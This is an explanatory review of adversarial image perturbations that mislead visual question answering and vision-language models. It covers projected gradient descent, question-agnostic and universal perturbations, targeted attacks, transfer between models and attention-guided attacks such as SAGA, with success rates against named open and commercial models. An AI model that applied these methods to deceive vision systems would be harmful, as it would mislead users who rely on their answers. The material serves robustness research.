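# Image perturbations that mislead visual question answering whatever the question

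## Background: how a model answers questions about images, and how an image can be altered to mislead it

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. A person supplies a photograph and asks "How many slices of pizza are there?" or "Does it appear to be rainy?", and a model returns a short answer. Most VQA systems today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Like other neural networks that process images, they are vulnerable to perturbations, which are patterns of small pixel changes. An attacker can add a perturbation to a photograph that makes the model answer wrongly, although a person would notice little or no change.

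An image classifier gives one output for each image, but the output of a visual question answering (VQA) model also depends on the question. Someone who alters an image in advance usually cannot know which question a user will ask. Attacks therefore differ in what the attacker must know. A question-specific attack alters one image to mislead the model on one known question; *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes early attacks of this kind. A question-agnostic perturbation is also made for one image but has to work on questions the attacker has not seen. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern meant to work on many different images.

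### The task, the dataset and the score

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced the dataset that set the standard for the task in *VQA*. They asked crowdworkers to write three questions for each of about 205,000 photographs, and told them to stump a "smart robot" that could already name every object in the scene. Ten other people then answered each question in a word or a short phrase. The questions about one picture may concern quite different parts of it, such as the colour of a shoe in one corner and the weather in the background.

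Many of the questions could be answered without the picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. Models learn these patterns in training and so tend to give answers that suit the wording of the question regardless of the image. This tendency is called a language prior.

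VQA v2, the dataset behind many of the attack studies, was designed to make it harder for models to answer from the question alone. For each question and image, workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one in which the same question had a different answer. They found none for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the photograph they chose turned out to have the same answer as the original, so the dataset is only partly balanced. It has roughly 443,000 training, 214,000 validation and 453,000 test questions. A model that receives only the question still scores 43.01%, and answering "yes" to everything scores 24.04%.

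Those two figures help in interpreting attack results. Even if a perturbation destroyed all the visual information in a picture, a model could still score in the low forties by guessing well from the question's wording. If the score falls well below that, either the perturbation is steering the model towards answers worse than blind guesses, or the model is bad at guessing.

Many images in VQA v2 have only a few questions each, which limits its use for testing question-agnostic attacks. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, counted 40,504 images in the validation set, of which more than 18,000 have only three questions and only 50 have fifty or more. Their main tests use 50 questions on each of 32 images, so the 1,600 trials cover few different pictures.

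The VQA score measures agreement with the ten human answers. In its simple form, if $n$ of the ten people gave the model's answer, the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right).$$

An answer that two people gave therefore earns 2/3, or 0.67. The official evaluation does something slightly different, to keep machine scores consistent with the scores of human answerers: it leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. Take the same answer with two supporters. In eight of the ten rounds the person left out is not one of the two, so two supporters remain and the score is 2/3. In the other two rounds one supporter drops out and the score is 1/3. The average is

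$$\frac{8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{10} = 0.60.$$

By the same calculation, an answer with one supporter scores 0.30, one with three scores 0.90, and one with four or more scores the full 1.00. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) list these values for the official tool in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*.

The evaluation compares answers as strings of characters. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official description of the evaluation, it first converts them to lower case, removes articles and most punctuation, and changes number words to digits. A synonym gets credit only if some of the ten people who answered the question wrote it. In an example from Jolly and colleagues, about how vegetables are being cut, "diced" scores 100% and "cubed" 60%. People scored 83.30 out of 100 on the original dataset, so a model's score before any attack is not simply the percentage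 of questions it answered correctly.

### Where the question enters the model

Every design described here begins with an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region or patch. The encoder receives only the picture. The designs differ in where, after the encoder, the question first has an effect.

The VQA model that accompanied the first dataset computed one vector for the whole image and one for the question, multiplied them element by element and passed the product to a classifier. The attention models of 2016 and 2017 kept the regions separate. From the image features and the question they compute an attention map, a set of weights over the image regions, and then form a weighted sum:

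$$\hat{v} = \sum_r \alpha_r(x, q)\, v_r .$$

Here $v_r$ is the feature vector of region $r$ and $\alpha_r$ is its weight, which depends on the image $x$ and the question $q$. If the question is what a sign means, a model that works well gives most of the weight to the sign. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, then combines the attended vector with the question a second time and picks one of the 3,000 most frequent training answers. HieCoAtt, from the same period, applies attention to the words of the question as well as to the image. In this family of models, the question has an early and strong effect, so the classifier can receive quite different summaries of the same photograph for two different questions.

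Later models join a ready-made image encoder to a large language model through an alignment module, which turns image features into inputs the language model can process. In BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), this module is the Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors. Each query draws on all the visual features and gathers information into a single vector (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). One of the encoders that Li and colleagues used produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, which the Q-Former reduces to 32 vectors of 768, about a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer resizes these vectors, which then go into the language model ahead of the text.

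BLIP-2's Q-Former receives the question only when the model is fine-tuned on VQA data. In zero-shot use, without training on VQA examples, Li and colleagues append the question after the visual vectors, as input to the language model alone, so the same photograph yields the same 32 vectors whatever the question. When they fine-tune the model, they also feed the question's tokens to the Q-Former, where these interact with the queries and can direct them to the relevant regions. The zero-shot versions score from 49.7 to 65.0 on VQA v2 and the fine-tuned versions around 82, though the difference comes from the additional training as well as from the question. The BLIP-2 models that Zhang and colleagues attacked score between 45.64 and 62.10 on clean images, which suggests that they used the zero-shot version.

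InstructBLIP builds on BLIP-2 and always gives the Q-Former the question. In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) call BLIP-2's zero-shot features "static visual representations" and present their own as adapted to the "instruction", the text prompt, which in VQA contains the question. The instruction enters the Q-Former's self-attention layers alongside the queries and also goes to the language model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* treats giving the instruction to the Q-Former as the one architectural difference between the two models.

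Dai and colleagues also trained versions in which the Q-Former did not receive the instruction. With the Vicuna-7B language model, accuracy fell from 52.2 to 36.8 on iVQA, a set of questions about videos, but only from 49.2 to 48.2 on GQA, which has questions about single photographs and is closer to VQA v2. With a different language model, FlanT5-XL, accuracy on GQA fell from 48.4 to 45.9. The instruction therefore changes what the Q-Former extracts, but models trained without it keep most of their accuracy on questions about still photographs.

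LLaVA's alignment module is a projector, which converts each image feature separately, rather than a Q-Former. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, uses a single trainable matrix $W$ to map the image features $Z_v$ to vectors $H_v = W Z_v$ of the same size as the language model's word vectors. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and joins its output to the instruction's tokens at the language model's input. An image 336 pixels wide and high, cut into 14-pixel patches, gives 576 vectors, one per patch, compared with the Q-Former's 32. The question cannot affect these vectors before they reach the language model, where image and text are first combined.

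For a given image, the language model in LLaVA and in zero-shot BLIP-2 receives the same visual input whatever the question. In InstructBLIP and in BLIP-2 fine-tuned for VQA, the visual input varies with the question, so an attack on it has to handle more than one input per image.

### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

A perturbation $\delta$ is an array of the same size as the image, and the attacker adds it pixel by pixel. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ keeps it inconspicuous by limiting how much each pixel's colour values can change. Studies usually write the budget as a fraction of the full brightness range, 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Each change is at most about 3% of the range and is hard to spot by itself, but the attacker chooses the changes to all of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224-by-224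 colour image together.

Xu and colleagues instead limit the root-mean-square change over the whole image to 20 levels, which lets some pixels change much more as long as others change less. The root-mean-square change in an 8/255 attack cannot exceed 8 levels, so their attacks could change the image considerably more.

The usual method for finding a good perturbation within a budget is projected gradient descent. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's response moves away from the one the attacker wants to spoil, and it needs the gradient of that loss, which indicates for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The steps are these:

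1. Start from the image, usually with a little random noise added within the budget.
2. Run the model on the current image and the question, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each value by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull back any value that has strayed outside the budget or outside the valid brightness range (the "projection"), and return to step 2.

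In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_k, q)\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues take 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A pixel pushed the same way at every step would move 40/255, five times the budget, if the projection didn't bring it back within range. They also use the Carlini–Wagner attack, which sets no hard limit but subtracts a penalty for the squared size of the perturbation from the loss. This favors changes that raise the loss by more than they raise the penalty.

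In an untargeted attack, the attacker increases the loss, as described above, to get any wrong or changed answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen answer and decreases a loss that measures the distance to it. Both use gradients. If the attacker has the gradients of the model under attack, this is a white-box attack. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on another model and try it on the model under attack, which is called a transfer attack.

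### Three objectives

Let $L(x, q)$ be the loss for image $x$ and question $q$, and let every perturbation stay within the budget. The main kinds of attack then differ only in which losses are summed.

| The attacker works with | Objective | Fair test |
|---|---|---|
| one image, one question | $\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\, q)$ | the same image and question |
| one image, a set of questions | $\max_{\delta} \sum_j L(x+\delta,\, q_j)$ | the same image, other questions |
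| many images, many questions | $\max_{\delta} \sum_i \sum_j L(x_i+\delta,\, q_{ij})$ | other images, other questions |

A perturbation computed from one image and one question can depend on anything peculiar to that pair, including how the question's wording weights the regions of the image. If a set of questions is used instead, each step of the computation adds up their gradients, and a change that strengthens the attack on one question but weakens it on another tends to cancel out. These are called surrogate questions because they stand in for the unknown question that will come later. They don't have to fit the image. Zhang and colleagues draw theirs at random from all of VQA v2 and push the model's responses away from those it gives on the unaltered image. Held-out questions, which aren't used in the computation, then show whether the perturbation also misleads the model on other questions.

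When the sum includes many images, the same $\delta$ has to work on all of them. It can no longer depend on the content of any one image, so its effect must come from how the model processes images in general.

A simple inequality relates a shared perturbation to separate ones:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_j L(x+\delta, q_j) \;\le\; \sum_j \max_{\delta_j} L(x+\delta_j, q_j).$$

A single perturbation used for every question can never do more total damage than the best separate perturbation for each question. The two totals are equal when one perturbation is the best for every question. The gap between them is therefore one way to measure how much the attack depends on the question, though the measurement may be inexact because projected gradient descent finds good perturbations but is not guaranteed to find the best ones.

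### Four ways to count a success

Studies report either a fall in accuracy or an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack meets the study's definition of success. Four measures are in use.

Exact match to a target is the strictest criterion for the model's output. Xu and colleagues choose an answer in advance and count a trial as a success only if the model returns that answer. The success rate then depends heavily on the target, since the natural reply to "What color is the bus?" is a colour rather than a number.

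Under a much weaker criterion, an attack succeeds if the model's answer differs at all from its answer on the clean image, even if it changes from "diced" to "cubed" or from wrong to right.

Zhang and colleagues report the fall in VQA score, which takes the human answers into account and so can miss changes that the previous measure counts. Jolly and colleagues show a question that most people answered "no" but enough answered "yes" for either answer to earn full marks. An attack that switches the model's answer from one to the other doesn't lower its score. The fall also depends on the model's score on clean images, because a model that starts at 48 has 30 fewer points to lose than one that starts at 78.

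The last measure tests the reverse attack, in which the attacker takes a picture that looks quite different from the original and alters it until the model processes it as if it were the original. The attack succeeds if the model gives the same answer as it did for the original, even though a person sees an unrelated picture. Some answers would match without an attack. In the original VQA dataset, 38% of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and about 59% of those answers are "yes". If the answers for two unrelated pictures were independent draws in those proportions, they would agree on about 52% of yes-or-no questions.

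Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, with each answer scored as right or wrong. A perturbation makes 30 of the correct answers wrong and replaces 25 of the 40 wrong answers with other wrong answers. The score falls by 30 points, and 55% of the answers change. A study that counts only the questions the model originally got right would report a rate of 50%. If the attacker wanted the answer "bus" and got it four times, the targeted success rate would be 4%. All four numbers come from the same perturbation on the same model, so readers cannot tell which of two attacks is stronger just from a figure of 90% in one study and a 30-point fall in another.

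## Three views of what the question does to an image attack

Studies of image attacks on VQA models contain three accounts of what the question does once someone has altered the image. In the first, the question confines the damage. In the second, the damage happens in the visual features, before the question can make any difference. In the third, the question mainly limits which wrong answers an attacker can get. These accounts are interpretations of the literature, and a single paper often supports more than one of them.

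### The question confines the damage

A question makes some parts of a picture relevant and others irrelevant. A model asked whether the sun is setting needs to see the sky, and an attack on a cow in the foreground may leave the sky readable. The question's wording may also describe the scene, which makes the model depend less on the pixels. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that such context "helps to mitigate the effects of visual adversarial inputs".

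Cui and colleagues offered two conjectures about how this works. The first is that robustness depends on "whether the query is about what is being attacked", so an attack on the model's ability to recognise sheep should mostly spoil answers to questions about sheep. The second is that extra text helps the model, possibly by letting it match a description to damaged visual features. The first conjecture requires some usable evidence to remain in the image, while the second requires less and perhaps none. They even suspected that two of their models sometimes ignored the attacked picture and repeated the description in the prompt.

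The confinement view has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that a perturbation made against one question or one object leaves the model able to answer some other questions. Cui and colleagues argued only for this form, and they still called the models "generally vulnerable". Researchers who build stronger attacks accept it too. Zhang and colleagues cited it as their reason for developing question-agnostic perturbations, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, started from the observation that attacks fitted to one image and question often weaken when the question changes.

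The strong view is that a model's use of the question protects it even against an attacker who knows the question. This idea had some appeal for the attention models of 2016 and 2017, because an attacker would apparently have to mislead both the attention map and the final answer. Xu and colleagues treated it as an open question. They also considered N2NMN, which assembles a different network for each question and which they described as "potentially providing a buffer against attacks". They rejected the idea after testing both kinds of model, and none of the authors cited here defends it.

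*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) proposed a defence that changes the text "to counteract the effects of adversarial image perturbations". A language model that doesn't see the image rewrites the question in several ways and splits each version into small questions about single visual facts. The vision-language model answers them all, and a vote or a summary gives the final answer. The defence works to the extent that the attack depends on one particular wording. If a perturbation spoils the answers to every version in the same way, the vote will still give the wrong answer.

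### The damage happens before the question matters

In all the models described above, the image encoder receives only the picture. If a perturbation corrupts the encoder's output, the rest of the model works from corrupted features, whatever the user asks. Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, described an attack on this stage as "hacking the eyes of the model" and concluded that "attacking its feature extractor suffices". Their attack works in reverse, matching the original image's features instead of corrupting them. It is run once per image and never uses a question.

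In the ideal case their argument is exact. Let $f$ be the encoder and let $g$ stand for everything after it, including attention, the alignment module and the language model. The model's answer to question $q$ about image $x$ is then $g(f(x), q)$. If an altered image $x'$ has exactly the same features as $x$, it follows that

$$g(f(x'), q) = g(f(x), q) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Attention to a region cannot recover a difference that the encoder has removed, however elaborately $g$ uses the question. In practice the attacker only brings the features close together, so some answers may still differ.

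The more common attack pushes the features away from those of the original image, and here the guarantee is weaker. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, wrote that the perturbed features will "affect any downstream tasks and LLMs". For a version of LLaVA whose projector is a single matrix $W$, they proved that

$$\|\Delta z_m\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z_v\| ,$$

where $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the encoder's features, $\Delta z_m$ is the resulting change in the language model's visual input, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector. They assume that this factor is above zero, in which case the projector cannot cancel the damage.

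However, this bound limits how far the features move and doesn't determine which answers change. A perturbation might move them a long way in directions that matter for the colour of a bus and hardly at all in directions that matter for the weather. Although identical features guarantee identical answers to every question, changing the features doesn't guarantee that any answer will change. The strongest form of the visual-damage view therefore also needs the empirical claim that an attacker can find small perturbations that corrupt enough of the features to spoil the answers to nearly all questions.

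Zhang and colleagues place the weak point one step later, at the output of the alignment module. In InstructBLIP, the question has already influenced the visual vectors by then, so it isn't obvious that damage found with one set of questions should carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless claim that their random surrogate questions are good enough, though they acknowledge that they can't explain why. The perturbation may mostly corrupt the information that the Q-Former takes from the encoder regardless of the question. That would fit Dai and colleagues' finding that models trained without the question in the Q-Former keep most of their accuracy on still photographs.

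### The language side limits the wrong answers

An attack can also destroy the evidence for the right answer without giving the attacker control of the reply. A model under attack may fail to name the colour of a bus, for example, but still not answer "three" as the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues hypothesised that the language component "may prevent adversarial examples to fool the models with certain targets". In their account, success depends much more on the target question and answer than on the image. For one question they examined closely, the answers the model often gave for ordinary images were also easier for an attack to produce.

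A simplified scoring rule shows why this might happen. Suppose the model gives each possible answer $a$ the score

$$s(a) = b(a, q) + v(a, x, q)$$

and returns the answer with the highest score. The term $b$ is the language prior, and $v$ is what the image contributes. Suppose also that a perturbation within the budget can shift the difference between any two answers' $v$ terms by only a limited amount. An untargeted attacker needs just one wrong answer close enough to the leader, and for the bus "white" or "blue" may well be. An attacker who wants "three" has to make up a large deficit in $b$, and that deficit is the same for every image. Real networks don't separate the two contributions this neatly, but the sketch reproduces the pattern that Xu and colleagues described.

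On this view, the question offers limited protection. It can block an absurd answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Someone who asks the color of a red bus and gets "blue" is still misled, even if the attacker could not have made the model answer "three".

Some evidence also counts against a strict version of this view. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that makes the language model attend mainly to the image while it writes its reply. They found that the model can then give the same fixed reply when the question changes, even if the new question has nothing to do with the image. Their main example is a polite refusal to help. A refusal suits almost any question, so the language prior may do little to prevent it, but they report the effect for a range of target replies. The result also counts against attention as a defence, since the attacker manipulates the attention itself.

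### What each view predicts

The predictions are easiest to compare when one condition changes at a time. When the image changes, the attacker may either compute a new perturbation for it or reuse the old one.

| Condition | The question confines the damage | The damage is in the visual features | The language side limits the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altered image, new question | Fewer errors, especially on questions about other parts of the picture | Errors persist whatever the question is about | Errors may persist, but the wrong answers change to suit the question |
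| The attacker never uses a question | Much weaker than an attack made for the question | About as strong | Can spoil answers, but cannot force a reply that doesn't suit the question |
| The target answer does not fit the question | Hard, but so is a wrong answer that fits | No clear prediction | Usually fails, even where fitting targets succeed |
| New image, new perturbation | Success depends on what the picture shows and where | Succeeds on most images | Success depends on the question and target, hardly on the image |
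| New image, same perturbation | Works only if it hits the evidence the question needs | Can work if it exploits a general weakness of the encoder | If it works, the wrong answers vary with the question |

The visual-damage view makes no clear prediction about target answers that don't fit the question, because it concerns the evidence the model receives rather than the choice of reply. In the reverse attack of Chaturvedi and Garain, an attacker copies the features of a chosen picture to obtain whatever answer the model would give about that picture. The attacker doesn't need to know the question, and the reply will suit it as well as the model's replies normally do. But if no picture makes the model answer "three" to a question about colour, copying features can't produce that answer.

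There is no reason to expect a perturbation from the reverse attack to work on a new image, since it reproduces the features of one particular picture. But universal perturbations can work on new images. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that a fixed pattern aimed at the vision encoder alone degrades the whole model, as expected under the visual-damage view.

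The prediction about new questions is hard to test. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed perturbations to protect privacy. The altered image should make the model reply "Unknown" to questions about, say, a person's age, while it still answers ordinary questions about the scene. They report that this largely works, including on questions they hadn't used to compute the perturbation. An effective perturbation therefore doesn't have to change every answer. But the researchers limited the damage deliberately, by including both kinds of question in the objective. When some answers survive an attack, the reason may be that the attacker didn't try to change them, rather than how the model uses the question.

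### Which views can be true together

The visual-damage and language-prior views are compatible, because one concerns whether the right evidence reaches the language model and the other concerns what the model does without it. In the scoring rule above, a perturbation corrupts $v$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. If $v$ no longer carries any information about the picture, $b$ determines the answer, and the model guesses from the question's wording. If both views hold, it should be easy to cause errors but hard to force target answers that don't fit the question, and some correct guesses should hide part of the damage. To avoid counting language bias as a success of the attack, Chaturvedi and Garain discarded the questions that the model answered identically for the original picture and for a blank one.

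Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, similarly concluded that disrupting the meaning of a model's output is "a fundamentally easier objective" than steering it towards a chosen description. Their attack uses only the vision encoder. The result supports the idea that the two views are compatible, but it isn't direct evidence for the language prior. They asked for descriptions of images rather than answers to varied questions, and they steered the model by imitating another picture's features, so the difficulty of steering may lie in the encoder. A low success rate for targeted attacks is therefore not enough to support the language-prior view. A better test compares fitting and ill-fitting targets for the same image.

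The weak form of the confinement view is also compatible with the visual-damage view, since the two concern different perturbations. A perturbation made for one question can leave others answerable, while another perturbation of the same image causes wrong answers to nearly all of them. The strong form conflicts with the visual-damage view because, if using the question protected the model, no perturbation within the budget should reliably succeed, whether or not the attacker knew the question.

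The weak confinement view and the language-prior view are harder to tell apart, because a correct answer after an attack may come from surviving evidence or from a guess. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that LLaVA might "guess" some answers from the question alone. Mei and colleagues found slightly less damage in VQA than in image captioning and suggested that the model attends more to the words of the instruction in VQA. Those words might direct the model to intact evidence or just make the answer easier to guess. VQA v2 can help separate the two explanations because it pairs images that call for different answers to the same question. If an attacker alters both images, a model that guesses from the wording will tend to give the same answer twice and be right at most once, whereas a model with enough surviving evidence can still get both right.

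## Attacks on one known question, and whether attention protects the model

If the strong form of the confinement view is right, even an attacker who knows the question and has full access to the model should often fail. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2017 and published the results at a conference in 2018. They attacked two models, MCB and N2NMN, which scored about equally well on VQA. Both models compute attention maps and take their image features from the same pre-trained network, ResNet-152, but only N2NMN builds a separate network out of small modules for each question.

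### An objective with three parts

The attack is targeted. The attacker fixes a question and a target answer $t$, then searches for a version of the image for which the model returns $t$. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $a$ on the current altered image, let $p$ be the answer with the highest probability, and let $d$ be the root-mean-square change to the image in brightness levels. Xu and colleagues minimise

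$$-\log P(t) \;+\; \lambda_1\,[p \neq t]\,\big(\log K + \log P(p)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \max\big(0,\; d - (B - m)\big).$$

$K$ is the number of candidate answers, usually 3,000, $B = 20$ is the distance bound, and $m = 2$ is a safety margin. The bracket $[p \neq t]$ equals 1 until the target answer ranks first, and 0 when it does.

The first part falls as the target becomes more likely. The second penalizes the probability of whichever answer is currently most likely. Adding $\log K$ only keeps the second part from going negative, since the most likely of 3,000 answers must have a probability of at least 1/3,000. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the value Xu and colleagues chose, the two parts add up to a constant plus the logarithm of $P(p)/P(t)$, so each step aims to reduce the most likely answer's probability relative to the target's.

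The third part enforces the distance bound. It is zero while the change stays below 18 levels and increases by 10 for each level beyond that. Xu and colleagues proved that a high enough penalty keeps the best solution inside the bound. With their settings, the proof applies whenever the model initially gives the target a probability above about six in a million.

Unlike the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they ran for comparison, their attack does not penalize changes within the bound, so it can use them to make the target answer more probable. In practice it needed only about half the permitted change, with an average below 10 levels. It starts from the image plus random noise and takes up to 1,000 gradient steps, stopping once the target is the most probable answer and at least 50 steps have passed.

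### Plausible wrong answers almost always succeeded

Xu and colleagues ran the attack on four sets of questions, target answers and images, and counted only exact matches to the target.

| Set | Contents | Success on MCB | Success on N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100 hand-picked cases, each with a question that suits the image and a plausible wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
| VQA-A | 6,000 question–answer pairs, each tried on the same 5 images | 94.67–95.15%, depending on the image | 94.25–96.15%, depending on the image |
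| VQA-B | 10 question–answer pairs, each tried on 5,000 images | every image for nine pairs, no image for the tenth | every image for nine pairs, no image for the tenth |
| Wrong-type answers | 100 questions with answers that suit another kind of question, on 5 images | 7.8% | 4.6% |

The Gold set results are the most relevant to the strong confinement view. Both models answered all 100 questions correctly on the original images, and the attack changed every answer to the chosen wrong one. In almost every case, the model gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7. The Carlini–Wagner attack also succeeded every time, though the wrong answer usually had a lower probability.

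VQA-A and VQA-B are harder to interpret, because they combine questions and photographs at random. A trial also counts as a success if the model would have given the target answer anyway. One of the ten pairs in VQA-B is "Is it raining?" with the target "no", which is probably the normal answer for most of the 5,000 images. The scoring can also undercount successes. When the attacker wanted "to left" and the model answered "left", the trial counted as a failure.

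Still, VQA-B shows that the choice of image mattered little. On MCB, the only target answer that failed with every image was "playing wii", in reply to a question about why a girl is standing in a room with an object in each hand. On N2NMN it was "japan", in reply to "Who manufactured this plane?" Both question-answer pairs came from the half of the set that Xu and colleagues had chosen for being rare in the training data. But each model gave the answer that the other never gave, so neither answer was impossible for VQA models in general.

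N2NMN builds a separate network for each question, but this gave it little protection. It assigned lower probabilities to the targets than MCB did, so Xu and colleagues called it somewhat more robust. On VQA-A, however, the attack succeeded slightly more often against N2NMN than against MCB for three of the five images.

### Why attention did not stop the attack

In the weighted sum $\hat{v} = \sum_r \alpha_r v_r$, both the attention weights and the region features vary smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker who has the model's gradients can differentiate through the attention step as through any other layer. For a single pixel value $x_i$, the product rule gives

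$$\frac{\partial \hat{v}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_r \alpha_r \frac{\partial v_r}{\partial x_i} + \sum_r v_r \frac{\partial \alpha_r}{\partial x_i}.$$

The first sum covers changes in what the regions appear to contain, and the second covers changes in where the model attends. Attention can limit the first sum, since a region with a weight near zero contributes little to it, but the attacker can use the second to raise that weight. N2NMN's modular design doesn't interrupt the gradients either, because its module layout depends on the question, which the attacker doesn't change.

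Xu and colleagues compared attention maps before and after the attack for three images from the Gold set. In one, both models attended to a stop sign in the original image, which supported the correct answer. In the altered image, they attended to a street sign instead and answered that it was a one-way sign. In another, attention moved from the rail tracks to the windows, which look like those of a bus. The objective contains no term for attention, so these shifts were a by-product of the search for the target answer.

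This evidence consists of three qualitative examples, which can't establish how often the attention moves or whether the move causes the wrong answer. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the attacker may not need to move the attention. DenseCap marks regions in an image and writes a caption for each. Xu and colleagues tried to leave its regions in place and change only the captions. For all but 17 of 5,000 combinations of image and target caption, at least one of the model's top five captions came close to the target. In one altered image, the model still located the plates correctly but labelled all of them "a window on a building".

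### Answers of the wrong type

The low success rates in the last row of the table come from questions beginning "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" and "Where". Xu and colleagues gave each question a target answer that suits one of the other kinds, such as a colour for a "How many" question. They used the same five images, models and distance bound as in VQA-A. The main change was that the target no longer fitted the question, and success fell from over 94% to under 8%.

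That pattern concerns which answers the model will give, not which parts of the image the attacker can damage. A colour question depends on the same region of the image whether the attacker wants the model to answer "blue" or "three". So if the question had protected the model by making most of the image irrelevant, the attacker would also have struggled to produce plausible wrong answers such as "blue".

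One attack failed to make the model answer "partly" to the question "What animal is next to the man?" MCB's five most probable answers on the altered image were "yes", "middle", "on wall", "left" and "background", none with a probability above 5%, so the attack still left the model without a sensible answer. Xu and colleagues report only how often the target appeared in this test, so it's unclear how often the model kept its original answer.

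They also ran both models on 5,000 photographs without an attack, asking "What sport is this?" If a model gave an answer for at least one photograph, the attack could also produce that answer from a test image. N2NMN gave a narrower range of answers than MCB, mostly relevant to the question, which left the attacker fewer targets. This stronger language prior may explain why N2NMN looked slightly more robust.

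Images altered to fool MCB often fool N2NMN too, and vice versa. Of 100 images altered for MCB on the Gold set, 79 also produced the target answer on N2NMN, and 60 of 100 altered for N2NMN did so on MCB. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the ResNet-152 features that both models use. An attacker therefore doesn't always need the target model's gradients, even when that model processes the question quite differently from the one used to make the images.

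### Attention as a guide for the attacker

Later research used the attacked model's attention maps to help the attack. *Attend and Attack* (Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to produce a perturbation for a given image and question. The network's input is the image's features, weighted by the attention the attacked model gives them when answering that question. This untargeted attack lowered the accuracy of Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, another attention model, from 61.1% to 33.4%, while the best of four standard attacks lowered it to 40.8%.

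The damage depended heavily on the kind of question. Accuracy on colour questions fell from 62.3% to 12.8%, but accuracy on counting questions fell only from 31.7% to 30.9%. The model was already poor at counting, and if it mostly guessed numbers from the wording of the question, an attack on the image would have had little effect.

Sharma and colleagues noticed that attacks that distorted the attention map usually also changed the answer. When they asked what was in the top right corner of a picture, the attacks that misdirected the model's attention changed its answer from "tree" to "coca-cola", "chips" or "pole". As with the stop sign, these are selected examples and don't show which change caused the other.

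It's also unclear how much the attention map contributed to the attack's strength, since they didn't try the same network without the attention weights. Their comparison attacks look weak. Their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack added about 40 times as much noise by their own measure and still left accuracy at 48.9%, whereas Xu and colleagues' version forced a chosen wrong answer in every Gold trial. The overall accuracy before the attack is also hard to reconcile with the figures for each kind of question. If 38% of the questions were yes-or-no, as in the original dataset, nearly half of all the questions would have to be about colour to give an average of 61.1%.

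Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, using attention to decide where to perturb an image within a limit of 16/255. In this transfer attack, they compute the perturbation on three CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a text, and push the image towards a target caption. In preliminary tests, a single gradient step had more effect in regions that received more attention. When they attacked the most attended region, attention to it fell and rose most in the next most attended regions.

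There is a simple reason to expect this. Attention weights sum to one, so any weight that one region loses must go to the others. Suppose the attacked region $H$ had total weight $m_H$ and lost $\Delta_H$ of it. If the model's raw scores for the other regions stay the same, the weight of another region $R$ rises by

$$m_R' - m_R = m_R\,\frac{\Delta_H}{1-m_H},$$

which is proportional to the weight it already had. In practice the raw scores elsewhere change as well, and the measured correlation between a region's earlier attention and its gain was moderate, at 0.41.

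The full attack, SAGA, follows this order. It takes one attention map from an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, while that model describes the picture, then works through ten stages, starting with small regions that receive the most attention and moving on to larger ones. Kwak and colleagues tested it on seven closed models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4 Fast) and seven open ones, ranging from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3.8. They counted an attack as successful when a judge model rated the victim's caption as more than 0.5 similar to the target. The success rate ranged from 12% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 67% on GPT-4.1 and LLaVA-1.5.

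The choice of region made surprisingly little difference. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded 49% of the time when it perturbed the most attended regions, 47.2% with random regions and 46.2% with the least attended ones. The regions in the three conditions probably overlap, because they grow with each stage, but the result doesn't suggest that a model is safe from changes to the regions it attends to least. The order of the updates mattered more. Using the same regions in reverse order lowered average success across four models from 49% to 40%.

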